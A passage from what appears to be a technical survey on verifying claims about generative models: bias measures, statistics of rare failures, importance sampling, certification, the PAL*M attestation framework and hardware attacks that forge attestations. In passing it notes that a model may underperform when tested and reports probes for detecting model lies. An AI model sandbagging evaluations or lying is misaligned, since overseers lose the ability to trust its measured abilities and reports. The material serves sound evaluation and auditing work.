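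Biswas and colleagues assume that dishonest auditors do not coordinate and that the company cannot recognise audit queries. Attestation could strengthen the scheme. If each auditor's counting program ran in a TEE and signed its totals, auditors could not invent counts, although they could still choose unrepresentative cases.

### Which bias measures to attest

A bias measure is ready for attestation if the signed record contains everything needed to recalculate the number and the verifier can estimate how much the scorer's errors could have changed it.

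| Measure | What the record must include, besides the model and settings | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Forced decisions | The cases, their group labels and the exact question | Whether the model behaves the same way in ordinary use |
| Groups shown in images | The prompts, the attribute classifier and its error rates for each group | Whether those error rates hold for this generator |
| Net rate of stereotypes | The prompts, the names, how the model receives them and the judge | Whether people would agree with the judge |
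| Gap in answer quality | The same, plus the grading criteria | Whether real users' messages differ between groups |
| Share of answers that change | The prompts, both sets of edits and the rule for comparing answers | Whether the changes favour either group |

Forced decisions are the most precise measure and the right choice for a model that screens applicants, but they measure the wrong thing for a general chatbot. The share of groups in images is the best candidate among the open-ended measures, because people can label a sample of faces fairly cheaply and the correction is simple.

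The net rate is usable for gender if the judge runs inside the TEE or the judge's host attests it. For race, a correlation with human ratings as low as 0.34 is too weak to support a signed claim. Measuring quality gaps also depends on a judge, and swapping names leaves many of their possible causes untested. The share of changed answers should not count as a bias measure without a rewording baseline.

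Even the better measures support only narrow claims. A developer could attest that a specified judge found a 0.3% net rate of harmful gender stereotypes on 20,000 fixed story requests with names drawn from a published list, but "This chatbot is unbiased" is too vague to attest.

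## Averages, rare failures and claims that a model never does something

The evidence needed to support a claim depends on the form of the claim. A developer can show by sampling that its medical chatbot gives harmful answers about 2% of the time, but no number of samples can show that the chatbot will never recommend a fatal dose.

| Form of claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average on a fixed test | 2% of answers to these 500 questions are harmful | Enough answers to each question to average out the random draws |
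| Average over a population of uses | 2% of answers to patients are harmful | A random sample of patients' questions, with a confidence interval |
| Probability of a rare event | Fewer than one answer in a million recommends a fatal dose | Millions of samples, or a method that needs fewer |
| Worst case over all inputs | No prompt can make the chatbot recommend a fatal dose | A mathematical proof about the model or the system around it |
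| Absence of an ability | The model cannot plan a course of chemotherapy | A record of serious attempts to get it to do so |

Despite their name, LLMCert-B's bias certificates support a claim about an average over random prompts, not about every prompt.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a model fails on a share r of its outputs. The chance that n independent outputs are all free of failures is (1 − r)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean test, set this chance to 5%:

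(1 − r)^n = 0.05

For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so

r ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If n samples contain no failures, a verifier can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. With 500 clean samples, the bound is 0.6%, or one failure in 167 outputs. A bound of one in a million requires 3 million clean samples. At 2.4 seconds per output, the speed in PAL*M's tests, generating them would take one machine about 83 days. If one sample fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

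Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high for a popular service. At a million queries a day, that rate means one failure a day on average, and a 63% chance of at least one on any given day.

The rule also assumes a perfect scorer. If the scorer misses 10% of failures, the bound after 500 clean samples rises only from 0.6% to 0.67%. False alarms are a bigger problem. A scorer that wrongly flags 3% of harmless answers would flag about 90,000 of 3 million, and people would have to check them all before calling the test clean.

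The samples must also come from the population that the claim covers. 500 answers to one prompt give a bound for that prompt only, and one answer to each of 500 prompts gives only a loose bound on their average failure rate. Angell, Singhal and colleagues compared one answer per prompt with many in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). They gave five open models 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. Each model answered every request once at temperature 0 and 10,000 times at temperature 1, and a judge model scored the answers.

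| Model | Requests with a harmful answer at temperature 0 | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase could come from the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would find at least one "harmful" answer to 63% of requests, even if the model had refused every time. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge is more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

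### The exact probability of a memorised passage

Sampling is unnecessary when the failure is one specific text, such as a page of a copyrighted book or a patient's record from the training data. The probability p that a language model writes a given passage after a prompt is the product of its token probabilities, the same quantity that ranks the options in a multiple-choice test. As Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a single pass of the model is enough to calculate this. It takes no longer for a probability of one in a billion than for one in two. The chance that the passage appears at least once in n tries is then

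1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a passage has 50 tokens. The model gives 49 of them a probability of 0.99, but gives the remaining one 0.4 and a different token 0.5. At temperature 0 the model always picks the different token, so a tester would conclude that it had not memorised the passage. At temperature 1, the probability p of producing the whole passage is 0.99^49 × 0.4, or about 24%, and the chance of seeing it at least once in ten tries is about 94%.

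In 2024 Jamie Hayes and colleagues proposed measuring memorisation by the chance of extracting a training passage in n tries, rather than by a single run at temperature 0. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues applied the idea to books in 2025. They found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few books almost entirely, including the first Harry Potter novel, but that the models they tested had not memorised most books.

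Memorisation of training data is easier to measure in a generative model than in a classifier. A classifier can memorise training data too, but it returns only labels, so testers have to look for indirect signs of memorisation. For a language model, a program in a TEE can calculate p, the probability that the model generates a given passage from a given prompt, and sign the result with the hashes of the weights, prompt, passage and decoding settings. This figure has no sampling error, so the developer can't repeat the test and select a favourable result.

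The developer could still select convenient passages or prompts, so the owner of the text should choose both. A small p also shows only that the exact wording is unlikely. A copy with one comma changed has its own probability, and there are too many near-copies to check them all.

### Sampling from a version that fails more often

Most failures are not a single text. A chatbot can recommend a fatal dose in countless different sentences, and nobody can list them all. Importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed by drawing them from a modified version of the model that fails more often. Each failure then counts for less:

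estimated rate = average of [p(y)/q(y)] × failure(y)

Here p(y) is the probability of output y under the real model, q(y) is its probability under the modified one, and failure(y) is 1 if y is a failure and 0 otherwise. If the modified model is 10,000 times as likely as the real model to write a certain harmful answer, each appearance of that answer counts as 1/10,000 of a failure.

Angell and colleagues used this method to estimate how likely a model was to answer each harmful request. They matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Their reference figures came from 10,000 samples per request, so they could not check smaller estimates, such as their figure of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4.

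They also had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to get around the safety training. Rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the estimated probability for Qwen2.5-7B rose from zero to 14%. A very low rate for one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the rate stays low when the same question is worded differently.

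*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) tests importance sampling on much rarer events whose true probability can be calculated another way. The simplest event is a particular token appearing somewhere in an output of up to 50 tokens. At each step of an ordinary run, the model gives the probability that this token comes next. Adding up these probabilities until the token appears or the output ends, then averaging the totals over many runs, gives an accurate estimate even if the token never appears in any run.

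One test used GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters, and events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million. To get within a factor of ten of the true probability 95% of the time, the method needed about 1,100 samples, while ordinary sampling needed 92 million. Even with the time spent training the modified model included, the method used about 950 times less computing time than ordinary sampling.

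The method saved less computation on more complicated events. When three given words all had to appear, in any order, it reduced computation by a factor of 11 at best, and for the more common of these events it needed more computation than ordinary sampling. The reductions were also generally smaller on a Gemma model with 2.6 billion parameters.

A low estimate from importance sampling is less reassuring than an ordinary test that finds no failures, because the modified model may rarely fail in some of the ways the real model does. The estimate will then usually be too low, and the samples may not reveal the problem. The rule of three does not apply either, because the samples do not come from the real model. A dishonest developer could choose a modified model that misses the worst failures, so the verifier should approve the method in advance.

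### Estimates from inside the model

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how often a random input would make a model choose a particular token. They fixed the temperature at 0, so the randomness came from the prompts instead of the answers. The inputs were artificial, such as random strings of hexadecimal characters, and the models had one, two or four layers. Wu and Hilton ran 4.3 billion random inputs to establish the true probabilities, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

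The most accurate methods searched for inputs that produced the token and reweighted them, as in importance sampling. The next best, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), used the model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally, just before it chose a token:

1. The program records the activations for n random inputs.
2. It splits each set of activations into two parts that are uncorrelated across the inputs.
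3. It combines every first part with every second part, which gives n² artificial sets of activations.
4. It calculates how many of these would make the model choose the token.

With this method, 65,536 runs yield about 4.3 billion artificial cases. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

Wu and Hilton remained interested in such methods because searching for an input that produces an output can be hopeless even when the output's probability is easy to estimate. Suppose a model outputs the cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen hash, but treating the output as random gives an estimate of that hash's probability.

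Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reran the comparison on the same models and found that the search methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which replaced the zeros with positive numbers. An auditor could not make this adjustment in a real audit because the true probabilities would be unknown.

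Parulekar and Liu's method, GA-AMLS, estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. It finds activations that come somewhat close to producing the token, then others that come closer, and multiplies the probabilities of passing each stage. Six stages with a 10% chance each give a probability of one in a million.

GA-AMLS was less biased than QLD, which tended to overestimate. When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, GA-AMLS did better on two of the three models and tied on the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, QLD did better. A verifier who worries most about false reassurance might therefore prefer QLD. But both methods have been shown to work only for single-token outputs of tiny models, so neither can yet support a claim about a commercial chatbot.

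### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, used a method that does work on commercial models. They measured the probability of an undesirable answer to each test prompt, then used the highest of these probabilities to forecast how bad the worst prompt would be in a much larger set.

Let Q(n) be the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. In their data, the largest values roughly followed a power law:

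−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

The constants C and k come from a line fitted to the ten highest-scoring test prompts. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of a bad answer and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, it will be 2.7 for 10,000 prompts and 1.8 for 100,000. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts is about 1.7%, even though none of the 1,000 test prompts exceeded 0.01%.

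Jones and colleagues made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts and checked them on sets of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. When they forecast the probability that a model would write a specific harmful text, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual probability 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. This was smaller than the error of a simpler statistical model, which was off by a factor of about 250, but it is still large for a safety claim.

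The method assumes that future prompts resemble the test prompts, which fails if attackers adapt or people start using the model for something new. It also needs a probability for every test prompt, and measuring these by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate them. From 30% of their reworded requests, they could predict how likely the rest were to include a prompt above a given level of risk. Both studies produce a forecast, not a guaranteed limit, so an attestation should say this and include the test prompts and the fitted values.

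### Claims about every possible input

A claim about all inputs needs a proof, because one untested input could be the exception. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) introduced ApproxLine, an early tool for such proofs. An image generator converts a list of numbers into a picture, and moving in a straight line from one list to another can gradually rotate the head in the picture from left to right. The points on that line produce infinitely many images, and ApproxLine can prove that a classifier gives the same answer, such as "bald", for all of them.

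The program follows the whole line through each layer of the generator and the classifier. The layers break the line into more and more segments, so the program replaces groups of short segments with boxes that contain them. If every output of the last layer gives the answer "bald", the claim is true for the whole line. The boxes also contain points that no real image produces, so the program may fail to prove a true claim, but it will never prove a false one. It can also calculate guaranteed limits on the share of the line for which the claim holds.

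ApproxLine handled networks with nearly 100,000 neurons. Large language models are far larger, and the set of possible prompts is much more complicated than a line between two images.

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, avoided analysing the model's layers by putting a filter around it. Their aim was to keep a specialised chatbot on its subject, whatever prompt an attacker writes. For a health chatbot, the filter, VALID, would work like this:

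1. The main model, L, writes an answer y to the prompt x.
2. A guide model, G, trained only on text about health, calculates the probability of y without seeing the prompt.
3. The system releases the answer if L(y | x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), where N is the number of tokens and k is a limit set by the operator.
4. Otherwise L tries again. After T rejected answers, the system declines to reply.

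For every possible prompt, this guarantees that

P(system returns y) ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y)

The bound holds because L can release y only if its chance of writing y on each try is within the limit, and L has at most T tries. An attacker's prompt can make L more likely to write y but cannot change G(y).

Suppose the guide gives each token of a 20-token off-topic answer a probability of 0.01. With k = 2 and T = 1, the chance that the system returns this answer is at most (4 × 0.01)^20, or about 1 in 10^28. This bound applies to one exact answer, and there are an enormous number of off-topic answers. Adding up the bounds for all those with 20 tokens gives 4^20, or about a trillion, times the guide's own chance of generating one. The total is therefore a useful limit only if the guide generates such an answer less than once in a trillion answers. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot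 bound the total in practice, and they calculate certificates for a finite list of off-topic answers instead.

An on-topic response can also be unsafe. If a health chatbot recommends a fatal dose, the response is on topic, and the guide may assign it a fairly high probability.

VALID's certificates suit attestation in that a verifier can calculate the bound for any answer from G, k and T, without access to the main model, L. But the bound applies to the whole system, not to L alone, so the evidence must show that the public service uses the filter.

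### Claims that a model cannot do something

One success is enough to prove that a model has an ability, but a model that fails every test may still have an ability that the testers' methods did not bring out. For example, a tester who only had GPT-NeoX-20B choose among lettered options would have missed how well it could answer science questions in another format.

Testers can vary the prompt, give worked examples, provide tools such as a web browser, allow more time for reasoning or train the model further on similar tasks. They can also make more attempts. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts will probably fail a test with one attempt per task, but it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Jones and colleagues note that automated searches for a behaviour can miss it by searching the wrong kind of input. A model may also underperform when tested, so even a thorough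 test may understate what it can do.

A developer can still attest a narrower claim, such as "the model solved none of 200 tasks with these prompts and tools and ten attempts per task". If the tasks are a random sample, the developer can use the rule of three to say with about 95% confidence that the model would solve fewer than 1.5% of similar tasks under the same conditions. A signed log of the attempts lets outsiders judge how hard the testers tried.

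Such a claim can go out of date without any change to the model. If someone finds a better prompt next year, the hash of the weights will still match and the signature will still be valid, but the model will have proved more capable than the test suggested.

### Access, data and computing power

How thoroughly outsiders can test a model depends on what the developer gives them. Debates about audits usually focus on access to the model's internals. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, asked whether more queries or more computing power could make up for less access. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three kinds of audit. For each kind, they varied how much of the model the probe could see, how many queries it could use and how many parameters it had.

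| Task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating the parity gap between two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger probe |
| Detecting when a developer reports the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to internals |
| Detecting lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Access to one internal layer |

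These results fit the distinction between claims about averages and other claims. A parity gap is a difference between two average outputs, so an auditor needs only the outputs to measure it. But probes that tried to detect a swapped response from the classifier's label alone did no better than chance, however many queries they had.

Goyal and colleagues measured lie detection by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On average, a probe given only the text and token probabilities of 3,000 conversations reached 0.90. A probe also given access to the internal layer nearest the output reached 0.92 with 100 conversations and 0.98 with 3,000. Access to further layers added almost nothing.

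Developers often refuse such access to protect trade secrets. A TEE could offer a compromise by letting an approved probe read the internal layers and release only its result. The trade-offs between access, data and computing power may not be the same in other audits, since two of the three tasks used only small classifiers.

The lie detectors also did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, their average AUC fell from 0.99 on familiar kinds to 0.67 on new ones, and more training data often made detection of new kinds slightly worse. If a developer attests that a probe found no lies, the record should state which kinds of lies the probe was trained on and how well it detected other kinds.

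## Attesting generative models with trusted hardware

PAL*M was the first property attestation framework for large generative models. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Aalto University and KTH released it in January 2026. It uses the same basic method as Laminator, its predecessor for classifiers, but parts of Laminator's design did not suit larger models and datasets.

### Why the classifier design failed

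Laminator needs every file to fit in an SGX enclave's protected memory, and training data for a language model is often too large. The Pile, a widely used collection of text, takes up more than 800 GB. Software libraries use memory mapping to leave such a dataset on disk and load each record only when the program reads it. But the prover controls the disk. If the program hashed the file at the start, the prover could change records afterwards, and the signed hash would not match the data used to train the model.

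Hashing each record as it arrives would solve this, except that training programs usually read records in random order. An ordinary hash depends on the order of its input, so two training runs on the same data would produce different hashes, and neither would match the one the dataset's publisher released.

Large models also need graphics processors (GPUs), which SGX does not protect. An enclave can pass calculations to an ordinary GPU, but this is slow, and the results are trustworthy only with additional safeguards.

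Finally, nobody had defined the properties to attest for generative models. Developers fine-tune these models (train them further on a smaller dataset), quantise them (store the weights with less precision to save memory), and let people chat with them. Before hardware can sign a claim about any of these operations, someone has to decide which files the claim is about.

Earlier systems addressed parts of the problem. Schnabl and colleagues ran safety tests of language models inside a TEE. Atlas, a 2025 system, attests the steps a developer takes to produce a model. But according to Chantasantitam and colleagues, it leaves the GPU outside the trusted hardware and hashes whole files, so the prover could still change a large dataset after hashing it.

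### From challenge to signed quote

PAL*M runs on Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which isolate a whole virtual machine instead of part of one program. An ordinary operating system and machine-learning software can run inside the virtual machine without being rewritten. The host's hypervisor, the program that manages virtual machines, still starts the machine and supplies its disk.

The GPU is an NVIDIA H100 with its own protected mode. When the virtual machine starts, it establishes encryption keys with the GPU. According to NVIDIA, encrypted data then travels between them through a shared buffer. The GPU also produces a signed token that covers its firmware, driver and settings. If the host assigned an ordinary GPU instead, the token would be missing and the verifier would detect the substitution.

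An initiator, who may be a customer or an auditor, requests the attestation. Verifiers can check it later without contacting the prover. Suppose the initiator wants a model's score on MMLU:

1. The host starts the virtual machine from a disk image that contains the attestation software. The TDX module, a piece of Intel firmware, hashes the image before the machine runs.
2. The initiator sends the name of the operation, a challenge value and the inputs. The inputs can be files, links to files or an instruction to use the developer's own secret model. The host saves everything to disk.
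3. The virtual machine reads the inputs, hashes them as they enter protected memory and runs the test, with the GPU doing the heavy calculations.
4. The virtual machine hashes the score and collects the GPU's token.
5. The virtual machine gives the TDX module a record of the operation, the challenge and all the hashes. The processor adds the hashes of the disk image and the TDX module, and calculates an authentication code over the whole report with a key that no software can read.
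6. The host carries the report to the quoting enclave, a small Intel program that runs in SGX. The enclave checks the authentication code, in case the host changed something on the way, and signs the report. Intel calls the signed report a quote.
7. The initiator receives the quote, along with the score unless it is confidential, and passes them to verifiers.

A verifier checks the signature and the challenge. It then compares the hashes of the disk image, TDX module and GPU configuration with reference values from a trusted source, such as Intel or NVIDIA. Finally, it compares the hashes of the inputs and outputs with expected values, such as the published hash of MMLU.

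The developer's model stays hidden from the initiator and the verifier, but the developer can see the initiator's files because they pass through the developer's host in step 2. This doesn't matter for a public test like MMLU, but it would reveal a secret test to the developer.

### Hashing records in any order

To hash a dataset that arrives in random order, PAL*M uses a multiset hash, which depends on which records are in a collection and not on their order. The program turns each record into a number and multiplies the numbers together, keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime q:

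multiset hash = h(d₁) × h(d₂) × … × h(dₙ) modulo q

Suppose three records have the fingerprints 3, 5 and 7, and q is 11. Multiplying 3 by 5 gives 15, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 11. Multiplying 4 by 7 gives 28, which leaves 6. In reverse order, 7 × 5 = 35 leaves 2, and 2 × 3 is again 6, as it is for every other order. The program has to store only the running product, however many records there are.

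With numbers this small, cheating would be easy, since 1, 2 and 3 also give 6. The real system computes the fingerprints with SHA-256, a standard hash function, and uses a 2,048-bit prime. This makes it computationally infeasible to find another set of records with the same product.

Ignoring order lets the prover choose the order in which the model sees the records. The host could send record 2 when the program asks for record 1, and record 1 when it asks for record 2. All the records would arrive and the product would still be 6. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite earlier research showing that data order can affect how fairly a model treats different groups.

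The program therefore hashes each record together with the index it requested. In the toy case, the swapped records might have the fingerprints 2 and 9 instead of 3 and 5. The product would be 2 × 9 × 7 = 126, which leaves a remainder of 5, and the verifier would detect that the hash was wrong. The program can still request the records in any order.

This method works only if the program reads every record exactly once. For jobs that use only part of a dataset, a Merkle tree, which arranges hashes in a branching structure, can check single records with somewhat more overhead. Most published hashes are of the ordinary kind, so they don't match the hashes this method produces. A separate operation called binding reads the dataset once, calculates both kinds of hash and signs them as a pair.

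### What PAL*M can attest

| Operation | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | A dataset | The cleaned or reformatted dataset |
| Attribute distribution | A dataset | A statistic, such as the distribution of word lengths |
| Binding | A dataset | Its ordinary hash and its multiset hash |
| Training | Architecture, training data, configuration, tokenizer | The trained model |
| Weight optimisation, including fine-tuning and quantisation | Model, tokenizer, configuration, type of optimisation, and optionally an adapter and a dataset | The changed model |
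| Evaluation | Model, tokenizer, test set | A score |
| Single inference | Model, tokenizer, query | An answer |
| Chat session | Model, tokenizer, query | An answer and the full history of the session |

A tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers can train while leaving the original ones alone. Chantasantitam and colleagues define the properties of models as follows, with optional inputs in square brackets:

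trained model = Train(architecture, training data, configuration, tokenizer)

changed model = Opt(model, tokenizer, configuration, [adapter, dataset])

score ← Eval(model, tokenizer, test set)

answer = Model(Tokenizer(query))

answer in a chat = Model(Tokenizer(earlier queries and answers, then the new query))

The signed record contains the hash of every item in the formula, and the GPU's token if the job used a GPU. For weight optimisation, it also contains an identifier that selects Opt from a fixed list of methods. For a chat, it includes the hash of the whole history, including the new answer.

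As with Laminator, verifiers can link attestations through the hashes they share. For example, a developer might test a model and then release a quantised copy. The copy has a different hash, but a quantisation attestation proves that it came from the tested model. This does not prove that the copy would get the same score, so the developer also has to attest an evaluation of the copy.

The system should also work for image generators, since only the inputs and outputs differ, but its developers tested it only on language models.

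### What the evaluation definition leaves out

The definition of evaluation includes the model, tokenizer, test set and score. Unlike the definition of training, it does not include a configuration, so it has no separate place for the prompt template, temperature, random seed or scorer, all of which can change the score.

The signed record covers these choices only if they are part of the disk image, whose hash is in the quote. If the image contains a script that fixes the temperature at 1, a verifier with the source code can see that setting. If the prover can supply the temperature when the job starts, a quote for temperature 0 and one for temperature 1 could have the same hashes for everything except the score and the challenge.

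The scorer raises the same problem. For multiple-choice questions or BLEU, the scorer is a short piece of code that fits easily into the image. A judge model is a second set of weights with its own prompt and settings, and the formula has no place for it. A definition suited to sampled text would be:

score ← Eval(model, tokenizer, test set, settings, scorer, seed)

Adding these inputs should not be hard, because the system accepts new scripts for new properties. Chantasantitam and colleagues report that initiators and verifiers don't have to change anything when a prover adds a script.

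The definition of inference has a different weakness, which is that it uses an equals sign, as if a query had only one possible answer. The attestation proves that the model gave this answer on this occasion, which is enough to settle a dispute about what a chatbot told someone, but it doesn't show how often the model would answer that way.

### What the attestation costs

Chantasantitam and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on BookCorpus, a dataset of about 74 million sentences from unpublished novels. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Phi-4-Mini, which have 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, for the other model tests. They ran each test five times and averaged the results. The table shows the share of total running time that attestation added.

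| Job | Data on disk | Data in protected memory |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics of BookCorpus | 42.5% | 0.02% |
| Preprocessing 1% of BookCorpus | 37.6% | 0.4% |
| Training GPT-2 | 5.6% | 0.01% |
| Fine-tuning | 1.4% to 2.3% | 0.1% to 0.2% |
| Multiple-choice evaluation (MMLU) | 7.7% to 11.2% | 0.9% to 2.5% |
| Translation, scored with BLEU | 0.2% to 0.5% | 0.1% to 0.4% |

Quantising Llama uses no dataset, and attestation took up 4.8% of the time. Attestation took up 46% to 66% of the time for a single answer and 4% to 11% for a chat of 50 prompts.

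These percentages are shares of the total time with attestation, so they look smaller than overheads stated the usual way, relative to the time without it. The 66% means that one answer from Llama took 43.3 seconds with attestation and 14.5 without, about three times as long. The baseline job also ran on a TDX machine, so the percentages exclude any slowdown from TDX itself.

For data on disk, the relative overhead of hashing depends mostly on how much work the program does per record. The multiset hash takes 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds per record regardless of the job. That is a noticeable addition to a multiple-choice question, which needs only 27 to 41 milliseconds of computation. It hardly matters for translating a passage, which takes 2.4 to 4.8 seconds because the model has to generate text. Collecting statistics takes so little work per record that hashing was the largest part of the job.

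Attesting an evaluation of generated text therefore adds less overhead, relative to the test itself, than attesting a multiple-choice test. Few evaluations need to keep their data on disk. MMLU took up less than 30 MB of memory, so a developer could load it whole and keep the overhead to 2.5% or less. The 42.5% overhead for dataset statistics is harder to avoid with a very large dataset, but the developer incurs it only once per dataset. Elliptic-curve arithmetic cut the hashing time in the dataset statistics test by 47%, but the version tested is suitable only for public data because its running time depends on the records and could reveal something about them.

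For single answers, hashing the model takes most of the time. Hashing Llama's 15 GB of weights took 27 of the 43 seconds, while producing the signatures took less than one. In the 50-prompt chat, the program hashed the weights only once, so attestation again added about 29 seconds, this time to a job of nearly four minutes. In a 500-prompt chat, attestation would take roughly 1% of the time.

In *Towards Verifiable ML Properties using Trusted Hardware*, Duddu suggests spreading the overhead of attestation over many answers or, as in Laminator, attesting a signing key once and reusing it. Reusing a key would save little for a large language model. Keeping the model in protected memory between answers saves much more, because the program does not have to hash it again.

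Nobody has shown how these overheads grow for the largest models. At about 2 seconds per gigabyte, hashing a terabyte of weights would take around half an hour, which is tolerable for a long evaluation. But the prototype had one GPU with 94 GB of memory, and its design assumes that the model fits. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest quantising models that are too large, which would change the model under test. In a larger training run, each machine could attest its own part of the data, and multiplying the multiset hashes would give the hash of the full dataset. The researchers leave open how to handle machines that fail or cheat.

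### Challenges, sessions and selective reporting

The challenge value shows that a quote is fresh. Because the verifier may not be involved until months after the test, Chantasantitam and colleagues recommend deriving the challenge from a timestamp instead of from a random number that the verifier picks. This does not stop a developer from publishing the best of many runs.

One proposal for single answers is to have verifiers publish random challenges that expire, which limits how long a prover can keep trying for a favourable answer. If a challenge lasts ten minutes and each attested answer takes 43 seconds, a prover can finish 13 attempts on one machine or 130 on ten.

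They also propose that verifiers accept only chat-session attestations. The signed record then includes every earlier answer in the session, so the prover cannot drop an unfavorable one from the middle. The prover can still abandon a session that goes badly and start another. Sessions also change what the test measures, because the model sees all the earlier questions and answers when it responds. A model may score differently when it answers 500 questions in one long chat than when it answers each in a new chat.

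Calculating the seed from a published statement and a random value generated afterwards would be a stronger defence, as long as a public list also showed abandoned runs. PAL*M could support this if the seed were one of its attested inputs.

### What the formal proof assumes

Chantasantitam and colleagues checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches all possible runs of a protocol for one that breaks a stated rule. They assumed an attacker who controls the network, disk and hypervisor. They proved that whenever a verifier accepts a quote, the quoting enclave signed it, the output came from the stated operation and inputs, and the virtual machine started from the disk image named in the quote. They also proved that the attacker learns neither the signing keys nor any output marked as secret. The proof covers both public and secret outputs, whether the data is in memory or on disk.

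One step for data on disk needed a manual proof. The proof shows that a prover who sends false records without changing the multiset hash must have found two different collections with the same hash, which is assumed to be infeasible.

The proof treats the output as fully determined by the operation and inputs. For a sampled answer, this is true only if the random seed counts as an input.

The proof also treats the virtual machine and the GPU as a single trusted unit and does not model a host that reassigns the GPU. The wider threat model assumes that Intel and NVIDIA built their parts correctly. It excludes physical attacks on the machine and side channels, which let an attacker infer secrets from signals such as timing.

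### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers had already carried out such physical attacks before PAL*M appeared. In 2025, two groups published WireTap and Battering RAM, attacks on SGX that use a device placed between the processor and its memory. Intel acknowledges that both can be used against the keys that sign attestations. In October, a third attack, TEE.fail, extended such attacks to newer servers and to TDX and AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP. CyberInsider reports that the equipment cost less than $1,000. The researchers also passed NVIDIA's attestation check while running GPU work outside the protected environment.

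Anyone with a stolen signing key can sign a statement that any model got any score on any test, without running the test. TEE.fail presents a bot that issued fake attestations with a genuine Intel key. Intel responded by updating its lists of revoked certificates, but a verifier using an old copy will still accept the fakes.

Neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix the underlying weakness in existing products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not providing mitigations.

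That position is easier to defend for the usual customer of these products, who rents a server and worries about malicious software on it. In property attestation, the prover is the one with a motive to cheat, and it may own the server and be able to physically open it at any time.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, disclosed in September 2026, that uses a small device with parts costing $159 to interfere with what the processor writes to memory. On TDX, an attacker can start a virtual machine with any software and obtain a valid report that carries the hash of a legitimate virtual machine. A dishonest developer could run a program that always prints 95% and pass it off as the approved test. An optional stronger memory protection in TDX does not prevent the forgery. Intel and AMD again called the attack out of scope, according to SC Media's *DDRop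 attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, and the researchers do not think a simple software patch is possible.

For now, the best protection is to keep the prover away from the machine. Intel advises anyone relying on an attestation to find out how well the hardware is physically protected, and notes that a platform's owner can use its certificates to show which machines it controls. After TEE.fail, several companies that run TEE services started Proof of Cloud to check that one another's servers are in guarded data centres. Secret Labs, one of the founders, considers physical access in such places effectively impossible. De Meulemeester's group is less confident and lists rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and government orders as possible routes to access.

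A developer who rents the machine from a company with no stake in the result would need an accomplice or a break-in to forge a score by these methods. A quote from a machine the developer owns is weak evidence if the developer is willing to build or buy such a device. Developers with their own data centres should therefore run attested tests on someone else's hardware.

### Software flaws and hidden leaks

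Some attacks need no physical access. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of TDX that Google carried out with Intel in 2025. The review found five vulnerabilities and 35 lesser bugs and weaknesses, according to SecurityWeek. One of the five vulnerabilities let the host defeat TDX's protection completely. Intel fixed all five, then released further firmware updates in August 2026 for flaws it rated as high severity (Intel, 2026).

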